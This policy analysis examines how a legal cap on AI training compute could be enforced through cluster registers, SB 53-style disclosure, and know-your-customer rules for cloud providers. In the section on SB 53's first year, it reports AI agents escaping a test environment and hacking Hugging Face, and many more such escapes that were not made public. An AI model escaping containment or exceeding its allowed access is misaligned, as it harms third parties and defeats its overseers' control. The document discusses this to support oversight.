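The register has to cover every cluster that could break the cap, and it has to stay current. BIS's proposal was weaker than the order on the second point. The order applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, whereas the proposal's trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one. Under a literal reading, a company could have declared a cluster, filed seven notices of no new activity and then stopped reporting while it kept using the cluster. BIS may not have intended this, because elsewhere in the proposal it described the duty as lasting for as long as a company met the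 requirements. A law that sets a cap should require owners to keep confirming which clusters they have for as long as they have them.

### Where the threshold for clusters should be

The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals the capacity of 100,000 of the example chips, which together perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster of 50,000 chips is half the size needed for registration, but it can perform the same number of operations in about 58 days, an ordinary length for a large training run.

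An owner of 50,000 chips would still have had to report a training run above 10²⁶ operations, but if it didn't, the cluster register would have contained nothing to raise suspicion. The order's cluster threshold would therefore have helped detect unreported runs only when developers used larger clusters to finish sooner.

A better threshold follows from the question of how slow a cluster must be before it can no longer break the cap in any reasonable time. Setting the hardware count equal to the cap and solving for the cluster's peak speed gives:

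cluster threshold = cap ÷ (utilisation × longest plausible run)

For a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a one-year run (about 31.5 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the threshold is 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 8,000 chips. This is less than a twelfth of the order's figure.

| Longest plausible run | Threshold (operations per second) | Example chips |
|---|---|---|
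| 29 days | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 100,000 |
| 90 days | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 32,000 |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 16,000 |
| 1 year | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 2 years | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4,000 |

How long a training run could plausibly last is a judgement. Developers usually train for two to six months and have good reason not to go much longer. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a developer could wait a year instead of starting a year-long run, then reach the same ability with a third of the compute. But a developer trying to get around a cap has fewer options than one competing without a cap, and might accept a slow run. One year seems a reasonable compromise, though a cautious regulator would choose two.

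The formula should also use the highest utilisation that a violator could plausibly achieve, because a cluster that runs more efficiently than assumed will exceed the cap sooner. At 60%, the top of the normal range for language models, the threshold for a one-year run falls to about 5,300 chips. If the chips could also use 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, it falls to about 2,600. With the draft treaty's assumptions and a two-year run, the formula gives the 1,600 chips mentioned earlier.

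A lower threshold would burden lawful businesses, since many clusters of 8,000 chips are used only to answer customers' questions and their owners would have to register anyway. This burden seems modest, because 8,000 H100s cost $250 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, and a company that can afford them can also afford to report their location and number. The greater burden would fall on the authority, which would have to deal with more than 15 companies. Finding the clusters would at least be manageable, since the researchers who drafted the treaty thought that a site with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find.

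The threshold becomes harder to justify as the cap falls. With a cap of 10²⁵, a one-year run needs only about 800 chips, costing about $25 million. With a cap of 10²⁴, it needs about 80, fewer than the number below which the same researchers expected detection to become quite difficult. For biological models, a cap at the order's figure of 10²³ would require registering clusters of eight chips, which fit in a single server. A national register of single servers isn't realistic, so a cap on those models would have to depend on other evidence. At any cap level, a register of individual clusters would do little to catch a run spread across several clusters that are each too small to register.

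### Two Senate bills

A president could revoke the order in a day because it was not a statute. Two bills would have put related duties into statute, so that removing them would take another act of Congress. Neither bill includes a cap on training compute, and the two have quite different strengths.

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million in funding. Owners of data centres with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would have had to report only the location and the owner's name, not the computing power that the executive order required. An authority could have used those two facts to visit a site, but not to calculate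 how soon its chips might reach a cap.

The bill would also have required cloud providers and sellers of AI chips to follow know-your-customer standards. They would have had to collect each customer's name, internet address, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it) and the place where it would use the product, and to report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. But the standards applied only to dealings with foreign persons, so cloud providers would have had no duty under the bill to identify the American developers that a cap also binds.

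The bill's main control on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations came at release. A developer would have had to test the model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and notify the office, which could then review it within 90 days and prohibit deployment. By then, the training that a cap forbids would be over. The bill defined a developer to include someone taking steps to start a training run, but it didn't require developers to announce the run. It also didn't expressly require them to hold back a model while the office reviewed it.

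Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to 10 years in prison, and breaking other requirements carried fines of up to $1 million a day. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the fines for that period would total at most $29 million, or about 1% of the chips' $3 billion cost. A company that expected a large commercial advantage from a forbidden run might pay that willingly.

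U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Congress.wiki's page on the bill lists no progress since its introduction on March 25, 2026.

Under this bill, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a public report every quarter on each AI data centre. The report must include energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and financing, but it need not include the number of chips, their speed or the training runs they carry out. Energy use is the only required item that indicates much about computing, and high energy use could come from training or from serving customers.

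The bill's powers to check this information are better suited to a cap than the information itself. The secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect facilities and make future permits depend on compliance. The permit condition could be a strong incentive for companies that plan to keep building. Unlike the powers in the Defense Production Act, these would apply to data centres directly, without an argument about national defence.

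The definition of a data centre is also worth borrowing. It covers connected sites under common ownership or control, so an owner couldn't avoid it by dividing a facility among subsidiaries. A site qualifies if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts would run about 14,000 chips. That exceeds the one-year threshold calculated above, but is much closer to it than the 100,000 chips in the order and in S. 5616. Power capacity is also easy for an inspector to confirm, but newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity, so a threshold in megawatts has to fall over time even if the cap stays the same.

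### What a cap would need beyond these rules

The biggest omission is a requirement for approval before a run begins. Under the order and the 2024 proposal, a developer only had to tell the government about its plans and could start training without waiting for a reply. A cap needs an application that states the planned number of parameters and tokens, the chips and their location, the dates, and the expected total under the legal counting method. Training above a certain size would be illegal without written permission, as in the draft treaty's middle band. The authority could then act against an unapproved run as soon as it found one, without having to prove that the run had already passed 10²⁶ operations.

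The approval threshold has to be well below the cap, so the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which equals the cap in these examples, would be too high. Half the cap would still be too close, because two reasonable counts of the same run can differ by 40% or more. A tenth of the cap, or 10²⁵ operations, leaves much more room for error. On 100,000 chips, a run that started without approval would pass that level in just under three days and would need another 26 days to reach the cap.

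Developers will object that approval causes delay, and an understaffed authority could hold up lawful projects for months. A deadline for decisions would help. S. 5616 gave its office 90 days to review a finished model, and checking a plan against a numerical limit should take less time than testing a model for dangerous abilities. An authority that can't decide within 30 days probably doesn't have enough staff to enforce the cap either.

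The authority needs running totals as well as approval, because a developer can exceed an approved plan by training for longer. A cluster of 100,000 example chips adds about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or 3.5% of the cap. If the authority wants no run to add more than 10% of the cap between reports, that cluster has to report about every three days, while a cluster of 10,000 chips can report every four weeks. A single schedule would be too slow for the largest clusters or needlessly frequent for small ones. Developers already track how much data a run has processed, so most of the reporting could be automatic.

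Each running total should also identify the cluster used, and each cluster's owner should list the runs hosted there. The order and the proposal covered both kinds of report but did not require anyone to link them. Linking them would give the authority a starting point for compute accounting.

It would then need the power to stop a run quickly. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to granting this. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a frontier model, initially for about 45 days, when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Proving that risk in the first month of a run would be very difficult. Under a cap, a missing approval or a compute total above the approved amount should be enough to stop the run.

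The executive order let Commerce revise its thresholds without Congress, which suits a cap that has to fall as algorithms improve. Under S. 5616, the Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress every two years. A 2025 bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Lawmakers have reason to keep control over a number that determines which companies may train which models. As a compromise, the statute could set a schedule of reductions and let the authority delay a step if it publishes its reasons.

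Congress has shown little urgency on these issues. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence goes further than reporting and would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. That regulator would still need to know which training runs were under way, but federal law does not currently provide a register of runs or clusters.

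## California's compute thresholds and reliance on developers' own statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the closest American test of a compute threshold, since there is no federal register. The law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold and doesn't have to tell the state its total. An earlier California bill would have also given the state information from the operators of large clusters, but the governor vetoed it.

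### SB 1047 and its two tests

SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to a new model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, using average cloud prices at the start of training.

The cost test could have exempted a run that was over the compute threshold. On the example chips used so far, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill covers it. Below $1.44, the same run costs less than $100 million and is exempt. A cost test is a reasonable way to spare small firms some paperwork, but it would be a mistake in a cap because companies could lawfully do more training whenever chips got cheaper.

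SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut the models down, and undergo outside audits. According to a July 2025 bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

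SB 1047's duties for cluster operators matter more for checking a compute figure. They would have applied to clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. When a customer wanted enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 1047 placed obligations on developers, compute providers and auditors, while SB 53 places them only on developers.

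Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He also objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a working group, which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The resulting law, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations despite Newsom's objection to regulating by size.

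### How a company comes under SB 53

A company goes through five steps, and it carries out all of them itself.

1. It counts the compute for each model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If training has only begun, it counts what it intends to use.
2. It classifies itself. With a general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations, it is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the law's duties apply only to this group.
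3. A large frontier developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework, but the company has to follow what it wrote.
4. It reports. Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Large developers also send that office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
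5. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks.

These documents don't include the training total. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis lists what a transparency report must contain, including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but the number of operations isn't on the list. The ban on false statements doesn't clearly extend to compute either, so a developer that understated its total would probably break the law by failing to publish the required documents rather than by lying about the number.

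The run in the earlier worked example took 9 × 10²⁵ operations by the model count and 1.04 × 10²⁶ by the hardware count. SB 53 doesn't specify which method to use. If the developer has no larger model, it can choose the model count, conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. If it planned from the start to add enough reinforcement learning to reach 1.13 × 10²⁶, the law covers it as soon as training begins, but the state could prove that intent only with the developer's internal plans.

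The Attorney General can bring a civil suit for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 1% of the $139 million that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at $2 per chip-hour. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the fines as applying to large frontier developers. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train above the threshold and have some duties under the law, but apparently face no fine for ignoring them.

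### What the legislature removed

The July 2025 version of SB 53 was tougher, and other drafts went further on some points. According to the committee, the legislature had narrowed the bill by September to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

| Provision | Earlier drafts in 2025 | Law as passed |
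|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General decides by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
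| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| False or misleading statements | Forbidden | Forbidden unless reasonable and made in good faith |

The loss of the audits was the most prominent change. The committee had delayed them until 2030 so that there would be enough AI auditors to do them. The audits would have assessed whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. An auditor might also have looked at the compute total, but the draft didn't require it, so restoring the audits as written would not provide a check on that number.

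The Attorney General's power to rewrite the definition was more relevant to compute. The Attorney General would have had to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify that it was covered. Both are among the main requirements for a cap's definition. The law as passed requires the Department of Technology to weigh the same two considerations, but the department can only make recommendations. A threshold that outsiders could check would therefore need new legislation.

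The exemption for statements made in good faith is sensible for predictions about risk, which an honest company can easily get wrong. It would be harder to justify for compute because, as the worked example shows, a developer can use a defensible method to get a total on either side of the threshold. A prosecutor would then have to show that choosing the lower total was unreasonable.

### The law's first year

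Outsiders can't easily tell which companies the law covers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, yet also describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which would mean the law covers nobody. That description looks wrong, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was already within a factor of three of the threshold, and by October 2025 outside analysts thought that a few models had passed it. Even specialists, then, disagree about how current training runs compare with the threshold. Much of what the public knows about training compute comes from voluntary remarks like Sam McCandlish's about the Claude models. Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations aren't frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are.

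There is no official public list of who has filed, because SB 53 doesn't create one. Companies post their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and the public records law doesn't apply to incident reports or summaries of internal risks. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised, combined figures.

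SB 53's reporting rules had their first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The July 2025 draft made a loss of control that damaged property rights reportable, which would have given the state a better argument for requiring a report.

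Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI under the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). As of early December, no lawsuit brought directly under SB 53 appears to be public.

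The complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled yet, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to disclose most of these incidents. But if the figures are right, the public learned of about a third of the cases OpenAI disclosed to investigators. A regulator that relied on public statements about training runs might get similarly incomplete information.

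The state hasn't yet changed the compute threshold. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by January 1, 2027. Newsom has meanwhile proposed a broader overhaul (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing and verification during and after training, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. He would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That cap would limit how companies develop AI, and a regulator could not enforce it by counting operations alone.

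Newsom has already signed two laws setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California may therefore restore some of the outside checking it removed from SB 53.

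### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. According to CSIS, the act, like SB 53, places no requirements on compute providers. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Legislators in Illinois and Michigan introduced bills that included outside audits.

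Michigan's bill has no compute threshold and instead covers developers that spend at least $100 million a year, with at least $5 million going to one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending leaves invoices and bank records that ordinary accountants can check. For a cap, spending is too loose a measure of compute to replace the operation count, but it could be a useful second trigger for reporting, because a company that spent $139 million on chips and declared no large run would need to explain why.

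### Whether published statements are enough

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions, so ARI expects it to reach only fairly egregious cases. ARI adds that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough". The working group behind the "trust but verify" approach had warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing how tobacco companies distorted public understanding of their products.

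Defenders of SB 53 think it is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows which safety practices work. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. AEI similarly argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A company that doesn't follow its published framework also breaks the law, and the Attorney General can use the company's own words against it.

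Ziosi and colleagues are not neutral observers, because their lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the report that SB 53 draws on. They do concede that California needs stronger evaluation and assessment, and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat which companies the law should cover as unsettled.

The defenders have a good case on safety practices. Even without an audit, a published framework lets outside experts compare companies and notice when one falls behind. Their argument is much weaker for training compute. The law doesn't require companies to publish their totals, so it creates no claim for an engineer or cloud provider to contradict. The state could also choose a counting method now, without waiting for companies to discover the right standard by experiment.

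ARI's objection is also more serious for a cap than for SB 53. The lawsuit against OpenAI followed an attack on another company, which had strong reason to notice it. A training run that exceeds a cap has no such victim and may produce no visible event, so people are less likely to discover it through press reports or suspicion.

### What a cap would need from a law like SB 53

SB 53's threshold equals the cap in these examples. Like the executive order's threshold, it would therefore have to fall to about 10²⁵ operations for the system to cover lawful runs.

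A national cap would have to drop the revenue test, or at least make it only one of several tests. The test protects small companies from paperwork, but a new company can raise the money for a very large run before it earns anything. A proposed California ballot measure defines frontier companies partly by valuation, capital raised or expenditure, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). Any of these would be better than revenue at identifying a startup with enough money to break a cap. A simpler option would be to apply the cap to everyone who trains above the reporting threshold, since few people do so by accident.

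Each developer would then calculate its compute total by a method the law prescribes and file it with the state, along with the number of chips, the hours and the utilisation behind it. The ban on false statements should cover all these figures. A good-faith exemption could remain for developers that followed the prescribed method and made an honest mistake. SB 53 already requires companies that redact a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, and the same rule could apply to the chip and job records that support a compute total.

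The filing would also need to arrive much sooner than SB 53's incident reports, since a cluster of 100,000 example chips uses over half the cap in 15 days.

These changes would produce a clear claim for which the company is liable, but someone else would still have to check it. The obvious starting point is SB 1047's duties for cluster operators, with an added requirement to report chip-hours to the state, so that officials could compare them with the developer's filing without first needing a reason to investigate. If the developer owns the cluster, the comparison adds little, and the state would need an auditor or inspector.

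### Whether a state could enforce a cap

A state has less power over a training run than a national government does. Many AI companies have their headquarters in California but can train in data centres elsewhere, and California's inspectors have no general right to enter a building in Texas. The state could demand records from a company that does business in California, but a direct ban on training in another state would invite a constitutional challenge.

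California might do better to forbid the release in the state of any model trained above the cap. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raised most of the animals in other states. Similar reasoning could support a ban on releasing models, and few large developers would want to lose the California market. But the ban would apply only after training, and a company could still use the model internally.

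Congress could also override the state. When the California working group published its recommendations in 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's main spending bill, according to Government Technology. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

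A broad federal moratorium on state AI laws would probably block a state cap and might block the reporting rules too. A federal transparency law could damage a cap almost as much if it barred states from requiring more disclosure than it did, because California might then be unable to ask for compute totals that Congress had chosen not to require. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor that states could exceed. Reason Foundation worries that developers will face a dozen conflicting definitions of a frontier model, and wants states to follow common national and international standards.

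Some coordination is possible without pre-emption. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a similar federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and a state with a compute register could likewise accept federal filings. A cap is poorly suited to state law even if Congress does not pre-empt it, because a developer can move a training run to another state much more easily than to another country. California could still require reports from developers and cluster operators within its jurisdiction, which would give a later federal authority several years of records.

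## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider's invoices provide a second record of how many it used, of what type and for how long. With an assumed utilisation rate, a regulator could use that record to estimate the compute used without asking the developer for information. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would require the provider to identify the customer and report certain uses. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, but only for foreign customers. To police a domestic cap, the duty would have to cover American customers too, and one authority would have to add up what each customer rents from different providers.

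### What a provider can see

Cloud providers already collect most of the useful data. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial providers and reviewed the privacy policies of large and small ones. They found that every provider keeps billing records, which a customer can hardly alter. Providers also monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some track activity inside the chips. They normally can't see the customer's code, training data or model. Some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents the provider from seeing any of this, but they still have to count the hours used to bill for them.

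As Heim and colleagues point out, a customer's total compute is an upper limit on any single run. A customer that rented 40 million chip-hours from one provider can't have spent 69 million of that provider's chip-hours on one model. A total above 69 million only gives the authority a reason to ask how the customer used the chips, because the customer may have trained several models or answered its users' questions. Even a company that only develops models runs many experiments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that the whole development process takes two to four times as much compute as the actual training.

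### The case for enlisting providers

Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still rent them, and no American provider had to verify who its customers were. Egan and Heim preferred monitoring to a ban on renting, partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. The same argument applies to a cap, since the authority could stop a training run on rented chips by ordering the provider to end it.

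Under this scheme, a provider would collect a large customer's incorporation papers, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general statement of how the customer planned to use the compute. The provider would check these against government registries. It would also track the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off access at the threshold if the checks were still incomplete.

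They think this is practical because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so the provider already knows the customer. They also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less or far more compute than the threshold. The second argument is weaker under a cap, because a cap gives developers a reason to stop just below it.

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers, which would each do something different for a cap:

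- **Securing.** Providers protect the models on their machines from theft. This matters indirectly, because a thief obtains a finished model without doing the training that the cap limits. Heim and colleagues think current security is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against hackers working for governments.
- **Record keeping.** Providers keep usage data and link it to a real company, so that investigators can later find out who used a cluster.
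- **Verifying.** Providers confirm the customer's identity and compare its declared compute with what it actually used.
- **Enforcing.** Providers refuse or withdraw compute, much as an airline can refuse to let a passenger board.

Enforcing may be the most valuable of these. The law could forbid cloud providers from supplying enough compute for a large run until the developer showed written approval from the authority. Developers that rent compute would then find it hard to start an unapproved run, and the authority would depend less on catching one within its first four weeks.

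### The rule that Commerce proposed

The rule would have applied to any American company or person offering "infrastructure as a service", rented computing power on which customers run their own software. The full text, sections 7.300 to 7.310, is in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

**Customer identification.** Each provider would have needed a written programme for finding out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would have collected foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and email addresses, and verified their identity before opening an account. It would also have logged the IP addresses they used, and kept all these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last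 used.

**Resellers.** Providers would have had to make sure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar programmes. If a provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip and how the model's weights would be secured. The rule set no compute threshold and left the technical conditions to later notices.

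For a planned run, the 15-day reporting period would normally have started with the contract, which is early enough. Runs through resellers could have been reported later. A reseller would have had 15 days to report to the American provider, and the provider would have had until 30 days after the transaction to pass the report to Commerce, but a cluster of 100,000 example chips can reach the cap in 29 days.

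The duty also depended on the provider having "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Under export law, this includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable, so a provider couldn't have protected itself by avoiding the facts, but lawyers could still have argued over what it knew. A trigger in chip-hours would avoid most of that argument, because a provider can't plausibly claim not to know how many chip-hours it billed.

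Providers would have certified their programmes every year and described how they detected large training runs. Commerce could have assessed any provider it considered risky and requested an audit of its identification procedures. Such an audit would show whether the provider had checked identities properly, but not whether its compute figures were right.

Providers with an approved anti-abuse programme could have obtained an exemption from identifying customers, but not from reporting training runs. Commerce could also have restricted accounts for particular foreign persons or countries linked to cyberattacks.

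**Penalties.** The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental large enough to reach the cap would cost $139 million. A provider that failed to report it could have been fined up to $278 million, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Wilful violations carried fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A penalty that grows with the contract suits a cap because a provider can't treat it as a small cost of keeping a large customer.

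### The rule's status in 2026

Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule. The comment period ended on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step.

The proposal's two parts now have different legal bases. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) based customer identification on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. As late as January 2025, President Biden issued a further order building on the first, according to the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Commerce could perhaps still finalise the identification rules, but it would need another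 legal basis for the training reports.

In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies*, that would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would also tell the intelligence agencies if certain foreign entities were using their services.

### American customers fall outside the rule

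The proposed rule stopped applying to an account once the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. An American company could have rented enough chips to use ten times the compute allowed by the cap without its provider having to report anything. Gottheimer's bill has the same gap, as did the KYC standards in S. 5616.

Limiting KYC to foreign customers made sense for a rule against foreign hackers. Executive Order 14110 also required American developers to report their own large training runs, so the government would have learned of domestic runs from developers and foreign customers' runs from cloud providers, but rarely of the same run from both. Heim and colleagues recommended extending KYC to domestic developers of the most advanced models so that the government could check their reports.

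The extension would probably need a new statute. The rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president control dealings with foreign persons during a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act covers American companies, but Heim and colleagues think its power to gather information is too limited to support continuous reporting and verification.

### What a domestic version would need

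A provider can apply a trigger set in chip-hours directly to its invoices, but the number is hard to choose. On the assumptions used so far, the cap equals 69 million chip-hours. At 60% utilisation it falls to 46 million, and if the chips also use 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, it falls to 23 million. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations take 60,000 H100s about 90 days, which is 130 million chip-hours. Since the plausible figures differ more than fivefold, the trigger should be below the lowest. Seven million chip-hours over any 12 months, about a tenth of the cap, would match the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations proposed earlier. It would cover anyone renting about 800 chips all year, which would cost $14 million. The law would also need conversion rates for chips faster or slower than the H100.

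**Beneficial ownership.** Accounts in different company names may belong to the same people, so the provider must find out who controls each customer. Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners to help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it, so providers would have to collect the information themselves. The authority should combine accounts under common control, but not merely because they share a 25% shareholder, since a large technology investor may own that much of several competing companies.

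Every provider would regularly report each large customer's total chip-hours across all accounts and data centres. American resellers would do the same for their own customers. The hours a provider sells to a reseller should roughly match the hours the reseller reports, so the authority can easily check the reports and avoid counting the same hours twice.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to identify customers who spread their purchases across companies, but they warn that antitrust law may restrict this because the providers compete. They mention private set intersection as one technical remedy. This cryptographic method lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Sending each customer's totals to a single government authority is simpler. No provider would learn about its rivals' customers, and the authority could compare the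 totals with developers' own reports.

### A customer with three providers

Suppose a customer rents about 11,600 chips from each of three providers and uses them continuously for 90 days, for a total of 25 million chip-hours at each provider. The providers follow Egan and Heim's scheme with the threshold set at the cap, so the first warning comes at about 35 million chip-hours.

| Day | Total at each provider | Combined total | Combined share of the cap |
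|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.3 million | 25 million | 36% |
| 60 | 16.7 million | 50 million | 72% |
| 84 | 23.3 million | 70 million | 101% |
| 90 | 25 million | 75 million | 108% |

No provider issues a warning, because each one's total ends at 36% of the cap. But the combined total corresponds to 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, which would be illegal if they all went into one model.

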